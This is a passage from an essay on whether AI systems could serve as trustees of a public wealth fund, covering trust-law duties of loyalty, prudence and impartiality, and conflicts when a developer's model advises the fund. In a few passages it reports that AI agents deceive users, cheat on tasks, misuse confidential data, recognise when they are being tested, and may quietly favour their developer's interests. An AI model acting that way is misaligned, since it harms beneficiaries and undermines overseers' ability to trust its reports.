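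Solum gave two further examples of hard cases. In one, a woman who receives the income from a trust for life suddenly needs more, and paying her would leave less for the person who gets the capital when she dies. In the other, a beneficiary sues, and the trustee must decide whether to settle and whether the lawyers are wasting the trust's money. Solum warned against romanticising human trustees, who often handle lawsuits badly. But he found no legal category of trustee limited to easy cases, so an AI trustee would need to handle new situations, questions of fairness and lawsuits.

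He thought a machine that passed the Turing test, in which a judge cannot tell its written answers from a person's, would more than meet that standard. This view is also outdated, because AI systems can now pass for people in conversation and still cite a court case that does not exist. In 1992 it was reasonable to expect that a machine that could talk so well would also be reliable.

Solum denied that a person who takes over from an AI system whenever a hard decision arises was the real trustee all along. Suppose Tom agrees to hold a flat in trust for Maya, on the understanding that a lawyer will replace him if anyone sues, and nobody ever does. We would not say that some unnamed lawyer had been Maya's trustee. The same applies to a program that runs thousands of trusts and calls for help with a few. This argument is persuasive for family trusts that are rarely disputed, but somebody would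 nearly always be in dispute with a fund for a whole population, so a person would often have to take over.

### Protectors and artificial directors

Reyes (2024), in *Trust Law and AI*, would accept AI systems as trustees of express trusts, which someone sets up deliberately, as Ruth did. These include discretionary trusts, in which the trustee chooses whom to pay and how much. He expects some difficulty with constructive trusts, which courts impose, usually on people who have done something wrong, but he thinks law reform could deal with it. Human "protectors" would assist the AI system, and contracts would provide a remedy for programming errors.

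The contracts would need careful drafting, because if Ruth bought the software, the supplier made its promises to her, and Maya might have no right to enforce them. The protectors raise a question like the one Solum answered. If they can overrule the AI system on anything important, the beneficiaries are relying on the protectors rather than the system, but if they can only advise, they give the beneficiaries little protection.

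Li (2024), in *Artificial Fiduciaries*, proposes adding AI systems to company boards as outside directors, because companies struggle to find truly independent ones. The AI directors would have duties of care and loyalty, adjusted to the way algorithms work. She borrows a test from the law professor Eugene Volokh, who argued that society needs compassionate judgement more than compassionate judges. The test is whether an AI system can achieve the results fiduciary law is meant to produce, whatever goes on inside it. Li concedes that AI directors may be biased or opaque, may dominate board discussions as "super directors", and would struggle with complex ethical dilemmas, so she wants them to work alongside people.

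Her plan is easier to carry out than making an AI system a trustee, because the company owns the assets and the human directors can outvote the AI. It would suit a fund run by a board. If Congress allowed it, an AI system could be one of the seven commissioners in the Sanders bill without holding title to anything. But Rhee argues in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* that nothing should run a business unless the law can subject it to duties and hold it accountable, and an AI director would still have to meet that condition.

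### Brown's case against AI trustees

Brown's *AI and trusteeship*, published in October 2025, is the fullest reply from trust law. He would let AI systems keep records, monitor investments and calculate each beneficiary's share, but leave every decision that needs discretion to a human. His legal reasons for this are much stronger than his claims about what AI systems cannot do.

Brown starts from the fact that an AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot owe fiduciary duties or answer for a breach. English trustees once had to do nearly everything themselves. The Trustee Act 2000 lets them delegate certain functions to agents, but Brown argues that it assumes the agent is a legal person who can bear responsibility. A trustee may therefore use an AI system as a tool but cannot delegate discretion to it, and its decisions count as the trustee's own. Even a human agent could not normally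 choose which beneficiaries to pay, because the Act's general power does not let trustees of a private trust delegate that choice. It may be the most important choice for a fund that pays the public.

American law is less settled. In *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine*, Palkowski asks whether an AI system can be an "agent" under the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model statute that leaves the word undefined. Solum had thought a trustee could probably follow a program's advice without breaking the rule against delegation, partly because a settlor can waive the rule and partly because using an instrument differs from delegating to another person. He also noted that courts had come to accept delegation where it was usual business practice, so they might become more lenient as AI became common.

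Brown's claims about ability rest on old cases. In *Lloyds Bank v Duker* (1987), a family trust held nearly all the shares in a hotel company. A widow was entitled to 46 eightieths (57.5%) of the trust's shares, and after she died her heir asked the trustees to transfer them to him. The transfer would have given him control of the company, and a controlling stake is worth more per share than a minority one. To be fair to the other five beneficiaries, the trustees had to sell all the shares on the open market.

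Brown's claim that such decisions are beyond AI's current capabilities was doubtful in 2025 and is wrong now. The extra value of a controlling stake is a standard topic in finance, and a leading AI system that read the will and the list of shareholders would very likely spot the problem.

He also cites *Buttle v Saunders* (1950), which requires trustees to seek the best price but lets them refuse the highest bid for good reason. He gives the example of a bidder in financial difficulty and fears that an AI system might simply pick the highest bid. A program built only to maximise price would do that, but a general-purpose model can weigh a bidder's finances if it has the information. The risk therefore depends on the choice of system and the information it is given.

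*Nestlé v National Westminster Bank* (1993), which Brown cites to show that fairness between beneficiaries takes human insight, supports him even less. The trustee was a bank that misunderstood its own powers and failed to review the investments, and the beneficiary's claim failed only because she could not prove a loss. Regular review is the sort of task AI systems do well.

Brown says that trust law depends on conscience "no matter how advanced AI becomes", so no test of ability could prove him wrong. Li would reply that good decisions are enough, but courts often do not check whether a trustee's decision was good. Brown notes that trustees generally need not explain how they used their discretion, and Solum observed that judges usually let such decisions stand if the trustee acted in good faith. This deference makes sense when a judge can question a human trustee and form a view of their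 honesty. It is much harder to justify for an AI system, whose written reasons may not match the process that produced its decision. An AI trustee would probably have to give reasons far more often than a human one, and someone would have to test those reasons.

### A company with a human manager

Lawyers have worked out how to get most of the effect of an AI trustee without changing the law. *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?* (Murphy, 2025) describes their plan. Murphy and his colleague David Hirsch devised it for AI systems trained on a settlor's wishes, but it would work with any other AI system.

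Ruth sets up a limited liability company, a legal person whose owners are not normally responsible for its debts, and makes it the trustee, with title to the flat. A human manages the company, but its operating agreement requires the manager to follow the AI system's directions. When the system decides to replace the tenant, the manager signs the papers. The company is named on the land register and can be summoned by a court, but the AI system makes the decisions.

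Murphy notes that most American states allow only individuals and certain entities, such as banks and trust companies, to be trustees. He also suggests making the AI system a trust director instead. In a directed trust, the director tells the trustee what to do. O'Brien's *Law Firms as Trust Directors* traces the attempt to standardise the rules for these trusts to a uniform act of 2017. But where a statute says that a director must be a "person", an AI system faces the same obstacle as it does in becoming a trustee.

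### Who would pay, and what the human would add

Suppose the AI system sells the flat for half its value. Maya can sue the company, but it may own nothing except the property it holds for her. The manager is not normally liable for the company's debts, though a court may hold him responsible if he knowingly took part in a breach of trust. She could sue the developer, but she would have to show the product was defective, and a poor decision does not prove a defect. Zucca says that under current rules developers bear only a small fraction of the harm their defects cause.

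A beneficiary of a directed trust might find nobody to sue. FFI Practitioner's *The Fiduciary Vacuum* points out that in many places the director need not be a fiduciary, and the law excuses the trustee for following the director's instructions. If the director then lets an AI system move the investments without reviewing each decision, everyone involved has an excuse.

Legislatures could close some of these gaps. The Ohio bill would make the owner or user of an AI system responsible for the harm it causes, even if the system is labelled "aligned". It would also let courts hold a parent company liable if it had deliberately underfunded an AI subsidiary. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks proposes allocating fiduciary duties partly according to how a system is presented to its users. A firm that sold an "AI trustee" would then probably owe more duties than a firm whose general-purpose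 model a fund had adopted.

None of this would produce enough money to repay a national fund. A government could guarantee the company's debts, but then the public would be paying for its own compensation through taxes. For a fund of that size, being able to stop a bad decision in time matters much more than compensation afterwards.

Murphy presents the human manager as a safeguard against the AI system's errors, which is hard to reconcile with an agreement that obliges the manager to follow the system's instructions. He would be a formality if he had to carry out every instruction, but the power to refuse any instruction he liked would put him in charge. A sensible agreement would give him a limited power to refuse, perhaps covering instructions that are unlawful, involve more than a set sum or rest on a plain mistake.

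Even then he would need time to understand what he was approving. Family Wealth Report calls the human in the loop "a legal fiction" when a system adjusts investments too quickly for anyone to review them. That human would resemble Solum's trustee at stage two, who signs for ten thousand trusts without reading them. But a collective fund's most important decisions are slow ones, such as who should receive payments or whether to use its votes to block a company's plans. A manager with his own staff and the right to say no could exercise real judgment on those decisions, even if he left the daily trading to the system.

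Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reports that Delaware is considering a law that would let AI agents manage companies. If such a company could also be a trustee, a trust might not need a human one. The AI system would need no legal personality of its own, because the company would hold title. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that granting personhood to advanced AI systems would be disastrous, and they want natural persons to stay in control. Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, which developed the Windfall Trust.

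## What would loyalty and prudence require of an AI steward?

Ruth's trust document requires Tom to spend the rent on Maya's schooling. He has to decide for himself whether the boiler will last another winter, whether a school trip to France counts as schooling, and what to do if a developer offers to buy the whole building. Ruth could not have foreseen every question. Trust law fills the gaps with two broad duties, loyalty and prudence, and lets a judge decide afterwards whether Tom complied.

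Economists would call this an agency problem. An agent makes decisions for somebody else, usually knows more than that person about what he is doing, and may want something different. The resulting losses, together with the expense of watching him, are "agency costs". Sitkoff (2004) argued in *An Agency Costs Theory of Trust Law* that the law should keep these costs as low as the settlor's instructions permit. They can be high in a trust because a beneficiary like Maya, who is six, cannot read a set of accounts or sell her stake as a disappointed shareholder can. In a later essay, Sitkoff called deterrence the core of fiduciary duty, which means that Tom behaves well partly because someone could sue him if he did not.

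In *The Limitations of an Economic Agency Cost Theory of Trust Law*, Tritt objects that this approach would turn trust law towards maximising wealth, when a donor may have wanted something more specific. Sitkoff's deference to the settlor partly answers this. But the objection still matters for a fund like the one Sanders proposes, whose steward would be wrong to count every lost dollar as a failure, because the fund might vote against a profitable plan in order to save jobs.

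People who instruct AI systems leave the same kind of gaps. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user has not said which customers the agent may target, how it may market the goods or how often it should report back. An AI steward told to "invest for the long-term benefit of the public" would have far more to work out.

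### The lease of a market

English courts split the duty of loyalty into two rules. Under the no-conflict rule, a trustee must avoid any situation in which his interests could conflict with the beneficiaries'. Under the no-profit rule, he must hand over any gain he makes from his position unless he had permission to keep it. *Keech v Sandford* (1726) shows how strict these rules are.

A trustee held a lease on a market's profits on behalf of a child. Before the lease expired, he asked the landlord to renew it for the child's benefit. The landlord refused, because a lease of market profits gave him no goods to seize if the rent went unpaid, and he could not hold a child to a promise to pay it. So the trustee took a new lease for himself.

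The child had apparently lost nothing by the trustee's renewal, since the landlord would not have granted the child a lease anyway. In the judgment, which Casemine's *Keech v. Sandford* reproduces, the Lord Chancellor did not accuse the trustee of fraud, but still ordered him to transfer the lease to the child, along with the profits since the renewal. The Lord Chancellor admitted it might seem hard that a trustee was "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". But if trustees could keep leases that landlords refused to beneficiaries, they would have little reason to argue with the landlords, and the Lord Chancellor expected that few beneficiaries would then get a renewal.

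The House of Lords was almost as strict in *Boardman v Phipps* (1966). A trust's solicitor and one of its beneficiaries used information they had obtained while acting for the trust to buy control of a company in which the trust held a minority stake. They risked their own money and improved the company, and the trust's shares rose in value. The judges ruled by three votes to two that they had to give up their profit, though they were allowed generous pay for their work.

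### Should a fair deal stand?

American courts call their version the "no further inquiry" rule. If Tom buys Maya's flat without permission, she can cancel the sale, and the judge will not consider evidence that he paid a fair price. She can also claim any profit he made or compensation for her losses.

Langbein (2005), in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty*, argued that the reason for the rule no longer holds. When English judges settled the rule around 1800, the Court of Chancery was very bad at finding facts. Witnesses answered written questions that lawyers had drafted in advance, and nobody could cross-examine them. Lord Eldon, who later decided the appeal in *Morice*, said in 1803 that no court could discover the truth in most such cases. Banning the deals altogether was sensible then, but modern judges hear witnesses and can demand documents, and professional trustees keep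 detailed records.

Langbein wanted to let a trustee defend a deal that involved a conflict of interest. A court would still presume that the deal was improper, but the trustee could save it by proving that he had made it prudently and in the beneficiaries' best interest. The court would judge this by what a prudent trustee in his place would have thought, not by his own opinion. Langbein pointed out that the law already allows many conflicts. Trustees charge fees, and banks deposit trust money with themselves. A judge may even approve a trustee's purchase in advance after asking whether it serves the beneficiaries, a question the strict rule forbids once the purchase has been made.

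Melanie Leslie's *In Defense of the No Further Inquiry Rule* (2005) defends the strict rule on the ground that beneficiaries can see little of what a trustee does. The trustee chooses what to record, and by the time beneficiaries learn of a deal, he has had years to prepare a justification. Under Langbein's rule he would carry the burden of proof, but somebody would still have to examine his evidence and find its flaws. Langbein would make the trustee pay the reasonable costs of a challenge if he could have sought a court's approval beforehand, which helps beneficiaries who already suspect something. Leslie also noted that courts had sometimes spared amateur trustees, usually on technical grounds such as finding that the settlor had implicitly permitted the deal.

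Langbein has the better argument when the trustee is a bank with good records. His proposal is harder to apply to an AI steward because it depends on a court being able to find out why the trustee acted. The steward could log everything it read and wrote, but its written reasons might not match what produced the decision. A judge who relied on them could be almost as badly placed as Lord Eldon to discover the actual reasons.

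In one respect, however, a court could learn more about an AI steward than about Tom. An expert could run the same decision a thousand times with the companies' names swapped and count how often the answer changed. The result would not be conclusive, because AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them, which *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists as a known problem. A reasonable compromise would allow Langbein's defence only if the fund had kept a working copy of the exact model that made the decision, and apply the strict rule otherwise.

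### Prudent investment

A loyal trustee can still lose money through carelessness, so the law also requires prudence. The American rule comes from *Harvard College v Amory* (1830). The trustees of John McLean's estate had bought shares in manufacturing and insurance companies. The shares paid his widow a good income, but they had lost value by the time Harvard and a hospital were due to receive the capital. The Massachusetts court refused to make the trustees cover the loss. It told trustees to observe "how men of prudence, discretion and intelligence manage their own affairs", avoiding speculation and considering the probable income and the safety of the capital.

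Later courts applied this more narrowly. Palkowski recounts that they judged each investment separately, so a trustee could be held liable for one bad share in an otherwise successful portfolio. Many trustees therefore stuck to investments that looked safe, but the inflation that began in the 1970s showed how much purchasing power those investments could lose.

Under the Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994, which most American states have adopted, a court now asks whether the whole portfolio's balance of risk and return suits the trust. It judges trustees on what they could have known at the time, and expects more of professionals than of amateurs. Trustees must also diversify the investments unless special circumstances make that worse for the trust.

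Spreading money around helps only if the investments do not all fall together. Suppose a fund divides its money equally among *n* companies, and each company's yearly returns have a standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary) of 40 percentage points. The standard deviation for the whole fund is

40 × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two companies' returns. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they move in lockstep. With five unrelated companies, the result is about 18 points. With five companies whose correlation is 0.8, it is about 37, hardly better than owning one. Fifty more companies of the same kind would bring it down only to 36. AI companies depend on similar chips, customers and investors, so their correlation could well be high. A trustee could hold every AI company on the market and still be poorly diversified.

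Anthropic's planned fund would start with shares in a single company, and the Sanders fund would hold only AI companies. An ordinary trustee in either position would normally have to consider selling a large part of the holdings. The Sanders bill would forbid such sales. A legislature can do this because the duty to diversify is only a default, but the steward could not then correct the fund's main financial risk.

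A trustee may also have good reasons not to diversify. Wilmington Trust (2024) describes a New York case in which a corporate trustee kept a large holding in Finch Pruyn, a closely held company, and the trusts lost money. The beneficiaries' claim failed because the trustee had examined several factors and reasonably decided against selling. The public fund's best reason would be that AI shares work like insurance. If AI companies became enormously profitable by replacing workers, their shares would pay out when many people's wages were falling. But the insurance would fail if the profits went instead to the companies' customers or to companies not yet founded. A prudent steward would record this reasoning and check every year whether it still held.

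### A steward built by one of the fund's investments

Suppose a public fund holds $1 trillion. It has $250 billion in an AI company called Alder, $550 billion in four of Alder's rivals, and $200 billion in government bonds. A trust company called Harbour holds title to these assets and follows the decisions of an AI model. Alder built the model, runs it on Alder's computers, and updates it every few weeks.

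Harbour owes the public loyalty and prudence because it is the trustee. The model has no legal duties because it is not a legal person. Alder has a contract with Harbour. If a court regards Alder as an agent to which Harbour delegated investment decisions, Alder also owes the trust reasonable care under the 1994 act. It is much less clear that Alder owes loyalty.

Now Alder offers to buy back 500 million of its own shares from the fund at $100 each. The model recommends the deal, and Harbour agrees. Experts later put the shares' value on that day at $110. A year afterwards, they trade at $140. The public's remedy depends on which rule applies:

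- Under the strict rule, a representative of the public could cancel the sale. The fund would return $50 billion and get back shares now worth $70 billion, or their value in money. Nobody would ask whether $100 had been fair.
- Under Langbein's rule, the sale would stand if Harbour proved that it was prudent and in the public's best interest at the time. Two independent valuations close to $100 and a real need to diversify might be enough, and the later rise would not count against Harbour. If Harbour could not prove this, the public could cancel.
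- If Harbour had been careless but nobody had a conflict, it would generally owe the $5 billion difference between the price and the value on the day.

Judges have used the larger measure. In a 1977 New York case that Langbein cites, executors with conflicts of interest had sold paintings from the estate of the painter Mark Rothko, and the court made them pay for the paintings' later rise in value.

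American law would probably not apply the strict rule to Alder's purchase, though it would if Harbour had bought the shares for itself. The Uniform Trust Code, a model statute from 2000, already lets a trustee defend a deal with its own agent or with a company that owns a significant part of the trustee. If Alder counts as Harbour's agent, the result is close to what Langbein proposed. If Alder is only a software supplier, neither rule clearly applies, and the public may have to prove that Harbour put Alder's interests first or was careless.

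The same arrangement creates several other conflicts. The table assumes that a court holds Harbour responsible for Alder's influence on the model.

| Decision | What Alder would prefer | Strict rule | Langbein's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to keep the Alder shares | The fund keeps them, since a big sale would lower the price | No sale to cancel, but Harbour pays for losses the conflict caused | Harbour pays nothing if it proves that keeping them was prudent |
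| How to vote on Alder's plans | The fund supports Alder's directors | A court may block the vote if someone sues in time | The vote stands if Harbour proves that it served the public |
| Whether to renew Alder's contract | Harbour renews it at a high fee | The public can cancel the contract and seek the fees back | The contract stands if Harbour fairly compared other models |
| How to handle rivals' confidential plans | Alder learns them through the model | Alder gives up its profit if it owed loyalty or confidence | The same, since the leak did not help the public |

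Cancelling a deal and taking back the profit are powerful remedies for purchases and sales, but they work worst for decisions about keeping or voting shares, which could matter more than the buyback. A decision to keep shares leaves nothing to cancel, and by the time anyone proves that a vote was biased, the company may have merged or dismissed its staff.

Alder's updates are a further problem, because Harbour might choose the model carefully in January and be following a noticeably different one by March. The 1994 act requires a trustee to select an agent with care, set the limits of its job and review its work periodically. Palkowski thinks a trustee using AI would need to check for conflicts at the start and review later changes to the model. Tracz (2026), in *AI and the Prudent Investor Rule*, adds that a trustee needs to know whether an investment agent uses AI. His practical reasons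 for caution are that markets change, financial data are limited, and most price movements are noise.

### Building the duties into the system

Since suing Harbour afterwards is a poor remedy, researchers have tried to make AI systems loyal and prudent from the start. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) proposed an early procedure with six steps. The designer establishes the system's setting, identifies the people it serves, assesses their interests and decides how to combine them. Then she checks that the system is loyal to those interests and as careful as its setting requires. The designer of a public fund would get stuck at the second step, because nobody has settled who the beneficiaries are. The fourth step would raise the duty of impartiality, which governs how a trustee balances one beneficiary against another.

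The third step, assessing people's interests, is technically the hardest. One method infers what people want from what they do, but many goals can explain the same behaviour, and people often act against their own interests. For example, if someone spends a dividend on lottery tickets, it doesn't follow that the fund should buy lottery tickets. The law sometimes avoids this difficulty by asking what a reasonable person would want, and Benthall and Shekman suggest combining the two approaches. They present the procedure as at most necessary for obeying the law, not sufficient.

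An AI system can be loyal by obeying instructions or by using its own judgement to serve somebody's best interests. Developers mostly train AI systems to follow the instructions of the people who use them. In the fund, the user works for Harbour, and the beneficiaries give no instructions. A perfectly obedient model would help a dishonest manager at Harbour as readily as an honest one. But a model that overruled Harbour whenever it thought it knew better would be hard to control. Trust law offers a limited answer by expecting an agent who sees a serious conflict to disclose it.

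Kolt discusses a design, similar to Langbein's rule, in which people would presume an AI agent was disloyal until it explained how its actions served the user. This would be useful only if someone could test the explanation. He also shows why deterrence, the core of Sitkoff's account, is difficult to apply to AI agents. An AI agent may not care about money, so a fine or a bonus might do nothing. A developer could try to make it care, but that would give it interests of its own and create the conflict of interest that fiduciary law exists to control.

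By January 2026, this work had grown into a broader programme that Kolt and colleagues, including *The Windfall Clause* co-author O'Keefe, call legal alignment. They describe three uses of law in designing AI systems. Developers could train systems to obey legal rules as if the systems were people, teach them how judges interpret vague language, or borrow legal structures such as the relationship between an agent and the person it serves. An AI steward would need all three, because it would have to follow the rules against theft and insider trading, work out what "prudent" means in a market nobody has seen before, and know whom it serves. Legal alignment would also require settling whose law applies, a serious question for a fund whose beneficiaries live in every country.

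Kolt and colleagues describe the law as a "lower bound", meaning that a system should do at least what the law requires. This standard works well for clear prohibitions but is less helpful for prudence, because there is no fixed list of prudent acts to check a system against, and even good judges disagree about hard cases.

### Putting the duties on the developer

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that the company behind the system should owe the duties. A developer controls how an assistant behaves and can change it at any time. Users come to rely on the assistant but cannot see how it works. If the developer also designs it to appear to act for users, Lange thinks the developer has in effect promised to act for them. The developer then owes users loyalty, care, good faith and candour, where candour means telling them what they need to know to protect themselves.

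On his account, as in *Keech*, a conflict is a breach even if it harms nobody. A developer must eliminate the conflict if possible, and otherwise neutralise it so that it cannot affect decisions. If neither is possible, the activity must stop. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed a similar rule, which would have made investment firms eliminate or neutralise conflicts in their use of AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

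Eliminating Alder's conflict would be difficult. The fund could sell its Alder shares, but a model from any of the four rivals would then raise the same problem. Harbour could run a downloadable model on its own computers, which would prevent unwanted updates but not remove any bias from the original training. Neutralising the conflict is more realistic. People with no ties to Alder could make every decision about its shares, and Alder could separate the staff who train the steward from those who manage its investors. If nobody could show that these measures worked, Harbour would have to stop using the model for those decisions.

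Lange writes about individuals who use assistants over long periods, and he worries mainly that developers train the assistants to keep people engaged. But a fund's beneficiaries may never communicate with the steward. Alder would therefore most naturally owe its duties to Harbour, and a cleaner in Manila with a share in the fund would still depend on Harbour to enforce them.

In 2016 the law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating digital companies as "information fiduciaries" for the people whose data they hold. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that such a company would have divided loyalties, because its directors already owe duties to its shareholders, who may profit from what harms its users. Lange reports that Khan and Pozen also doubted whether anyone could enforce the duties on such a scale, and feared that the fiduciary label would displace stronger measures.

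Benthall and Shekman answer that directors must always pursue profit within the law. If a statute required loyalty to users, breaking it would bring fines and lost business, so obeying it would also serve the shareholders. This works if the penalties are large and detection is likely. In the buyback, Alder gained shares worth $5 billion more than it paid, and a $50 million fine would not have deterred it. Lange responds by limiting the duties to relationships in which users clearly rely on the developer, and by requiring changes inside the company rather than depending on individual lawsuits. That makes his proposal more workable than Balkin's, but it does not change what is in the shareholders' interest.

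Public ownership would only partly ease the conflict. If the fund owned half of Alder, half of any gain to Alder's shareholders would go to the public. But if Alder bought back the fund's shares at too low a price, the other shareholders would gain at the fund's expense, and Alder's directors would have duties to both the fund and those shareholders.

### Cheating and disloyalty

AI agents can fail the people they serve without pursuing interests of their own. In 2025 Kolt found only limited, though growing, evidence that agents pursue such interests. But he noted that they can deceive users and may use confidential information for purposes the user never requested, such as training new models.

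They also sometimes cheat to finish a task, and even a low rate of cheating would be worrying in a trustee. If a steward had a 1% chance of cheating on each task, independently of the others, the chance that it would cheat at least once in 100 tasks would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Two models from the same developer may behave differently, so a prudent trustee could not rely on the developer's reputation. Harbour would have to test the particular model and retest it after each change.

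A low rate of cheating would be weak evidence of loyalty. An agent cheats when it breaks the rules of a task to get a better result, but it can be disloyal, by serving the wrong person, without breaking any rule. Alder's model could pass every test for cheating and still find slightly more reasons to keep Alder's shares than a rival's. Each recommendation might look sensible by itself, and the bias would appear only when someone compared hundreds of them.

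Galoob and Leib argue in *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out* that loyalty also depends on how a fiduciary deliberates, and that a commitment too flimsy to last does not satisfy the duty. Li's results-based test for artificial directors would not require either, and for many investment decisions good results may be enough. But past results are weaker evidence when another company can change the decision-maker overnight. If Alder replaced the model last week, even a spotless record would only describe the previous version.

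## How should a steward divide wealth between the living and the unborn?

Suppose Ruth's will leaves £1 million in trust, with Tom as trustee. Her son Daniel receives the income for life, and Maya receives the capital when he dies. Lawyers call Daniel the life tenant and Maya the remainderman. Daniel would like Tom to buy bonds that pay high interest, even if inflation slowly reduces the capital's real value. Maya would gain more from shares in growing companies that pay no dividends. Tom cannot fully satisfy both, and the duty of impartiality requires him to treat them fairly.

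A permanent fund for a whole population has the same conflict, with the living in Daniel's position and the unborn in Maya's. The conflict never ends, because each new generation takes Daniel's place once it is born. Maya can complain to a court when she grows up, but someone born in 2080 cannot object to what a fund pays out in 2030.

### Assets that run out

The conflict is sharpest when an asset earns a lot now and nothing later. In *Howe v Earl of Dartmouth* (1802), a will left annuities to people who were to enjoy the estate one after another. The annuities paid an income for a fixed number of years and then stopped, so if the first person kept every payment, little or nothing would remain for the next. Lord Eldon held that the trustees should sell such assets and reinvest the money in something lasting.

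The Ministry of Justice's notes on an English statute, *Trusts (Capital and Income) Act 2013* (2013), explain a two-part rule that later judges built on his decision. The first part requires trustees to sell "wasting or hazardous" investments in certain estates if they had no power to buy them. The second part limits what the life tenant receives until the sale, traditionally to 4% a year of the asset's estimated value.

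Say Ruth's estate includes a patent worth £60,000 that earns £10,000 a year and expires in eight years. Without the rule, Daniel could collect £80,000 and Maya would inherit a worthless patent. Under the rule, Tom sells the patent. Until he does, Daniel gets £2,400 a year and the rest of the earnings go into the capital.

The 2013 act abolished both parts for new trusts in England and Wales, unless the settlor asks for them. Most professionally drafted trusts already excluded them, and the Ministry of Justice says that other trustees either ignored them or did complex sums over very little money. The general duty to keep a fair balance survives, and it would matter to a fund that owned data centres. Their chips earn high rents when new but lose most of their value within a few years, so a fund that paid out all the rent would be spending its capital.

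### The Nestle trust

Brown cites *Nestle v National Westminster Bank* (1992) on fairness between beneficiaries. In that case, the Court of Appeal considered how a bank had run a family trust for 64 years. William Nestle died in 1922. His widow received a fixed annuity, his sons George and John later received the income for life, and his granddaughter Georgina took the capital when John died in 1986.

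The fund had grown from about £50,000 to £269,203. Prices had risen twentyfold over the same period, so the fund would have needed to reach about £1 million to keep its purchasing power. If the whole fund had kept pace with an index of share prices, it would have reached £2.6 million.

The bank believed the will allowed it to buy only a narrow range of shares, and it never asked a lawyer. Between 1922 and 1959 it changed an investment only once without being forced to by outside events. Lord Justice Staughton noted that some of the original holdings, such as Chinese government bonds, must eventually have become worthless.

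Georgina also complained that the bank had favoured her uncle and her father. Both had moved abroad and pressed the bank to buy British government bonds that were tax-free for people living overseas. The bonds grew slowly, so buying them seemed to benefit the two men at her expense. But the bonds also escaped tax if either man died abroad. At John's death the trust held £123,700 of them, and taxable investments would have had to be worth £259,953 to leave Georgina as much. The judges decided the policy had not been unfair to her.

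Georgina still had to show that the bank's mistakes had cost her money. The early share investments were all in banks and insurers, and by 1960 they were worth about 4.2 times their 1922 value, while the index had risen 6.6 times. Lord Justice Dillon would not treat the gap as proof of loss, since many competent managers do worse than an index. Her claim failed because she gave no evidence of what a prudent trustee would have earned with a wider range of shares. Dillon said that she could easily have proved a loss if the bank had held no shares at all.

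None of the judges admired the bank. Lord Justice Leggatt wrote that no one who read the case would choose the bank to manage investments, but he added that courts judge a trustee more by "absence of proven default" than by success.

This is a discouraging precedent for future generations. Georgina was an identifiable beneficiary with a lawyer and decades of bank records, and she still could not prove what she had lost. The founders of a collective fund could make such losses easier to prove by choosing a benchmark at the start and requiring the steward to justify any large shortfall. One of Dillon's objections to the index, that a small fund cannot hold all the leading shares, would not apply to a fund with trillions of dollars.

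### Fair treatment and equal shares

American statutes give little detail about what impartiality requires. The Maine Legislature's *Impartiality* requires a trustee to give "due regard to the beneficiaries' respective interests" when investing, managing and distributing the property. The Illinois General Assembly's *Impartiality* adds that the trustee must treat them "equitably" in light of the trust's purposes and terms, including any wish to favour one of them. Another version, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Impartiality*, states explicitly that this does not mean treating them equally.

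English courts give trustees about as much room. CMS's *Edge -v- Pensions Ombudsman* describes how the trustees of a pension scheme for industrial training boards used a surplus to improve benefits for current workers and reduce contributions, but gave pensioners nothing. The Pensions Ombudsman, who handles complaints about such schemes, found that the trustees had breached their duty to act impartially, but the courts disagreed. According to CMS Law-Now's *Edge v Pensions Ombudsman* (1999), the Court of Appeal held that this is only the ordinary duty to use any discretionary power for its proper purpose and consider what is relevant.

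A steward who spent a whole year's surplus on one generation might be within the law if it had properly considered the other generations. The Canadian article *Policing Investment Decisions of Trustees* observes that it is easier to speak of an even hand than to give the duty "a practical bite" when someone complains about the choice of investments.

In *Nestle*, Staughton thought a trustee could lean towards income if the life tenant was very poor and the remainderman already rich, but should first verify the facts. The bank never checked, and John, who constantly demanded more income, turned out to own £330,000 of investments in Guernsey.

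### Adjusting income and paying a percentage

Much of the trouble comes from tying Daniel's payments to what the law classifies as income. If Tom invests the £1 million in shares that rise by 5% and pay a 1% dividend, Daniel gets £10,000 and Maya benefits from £50,000 in growth. To treat Daniel fairly, Tom may have to choose a worse investment that pays more of its return in cash.

American law developed two solutions to this problem. The first is the power to adjust, which a model statute gave trustees in 1997. Tom can invest for the highest sensible total return and then move part of it between income and capital, for example by giving Daniel £25,000 of the growth. He may do this only if he invests prudently, the trust ties payments to income, and he could not otherwise be impartial. A judge will interfere only if Tom abuses the power.

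Tan (2020) objects in *Legal Constraints to Total Return Investment by Trustees* that reforms of this kind overlook the trustee's duty to keep the capital intact. The objection is weak in a good year, when Tom can pay Daniel out of growth and still leave the capital larger than before. It is stronger after a crash, when Daniel's bills are the same and any adjustment in his favour reduces what Maya will inherit.

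The other device is a percentage trust, which Americans call a unitrust. Tom pays Daniel a fixed percentage of the fund's total value each year, whatever form the return takes. An early Pennsylvania statute set the rate at 4% of the fund's average value over three years, and Delaware let trustees choose a rate between 3% and 5%. Daniel and Maya now both want the fund to grow, so they have less reason to quarrel over bonds and shares, though they can still disagree about the percentage.

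Averaging makes payments steadier, but it also makes the fund pay out a larger share of its assets after they fall in value. Suppose a $7 trillion fund pays 5% of its average value over the past three years and then halves in value. The average falls only to $5.83 trillion, so the fund pays about $292 billion, which is 8.3% of what it has left.

A percentage trust also needs assets that the trustee can value and sell. The fund proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders's office could not sell its shares, so it would work more like an old-fashioned income trust, even though the office describes a 5% annual dividend. If the companies whose shares it held reinvested all their profits, the living would get nothing while the fund grew for their descendants.

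### How much can a fund pay?

Let *r* be the fund's yearly return after inflation and costs, *p* the share of its value that it pays out at the start of each year, and *n* the yearly growth in the number of people it serves. With no new contributions, a fund that starts at *F* will be worth

F × [(1 − p)(1 + r)]ᵗ

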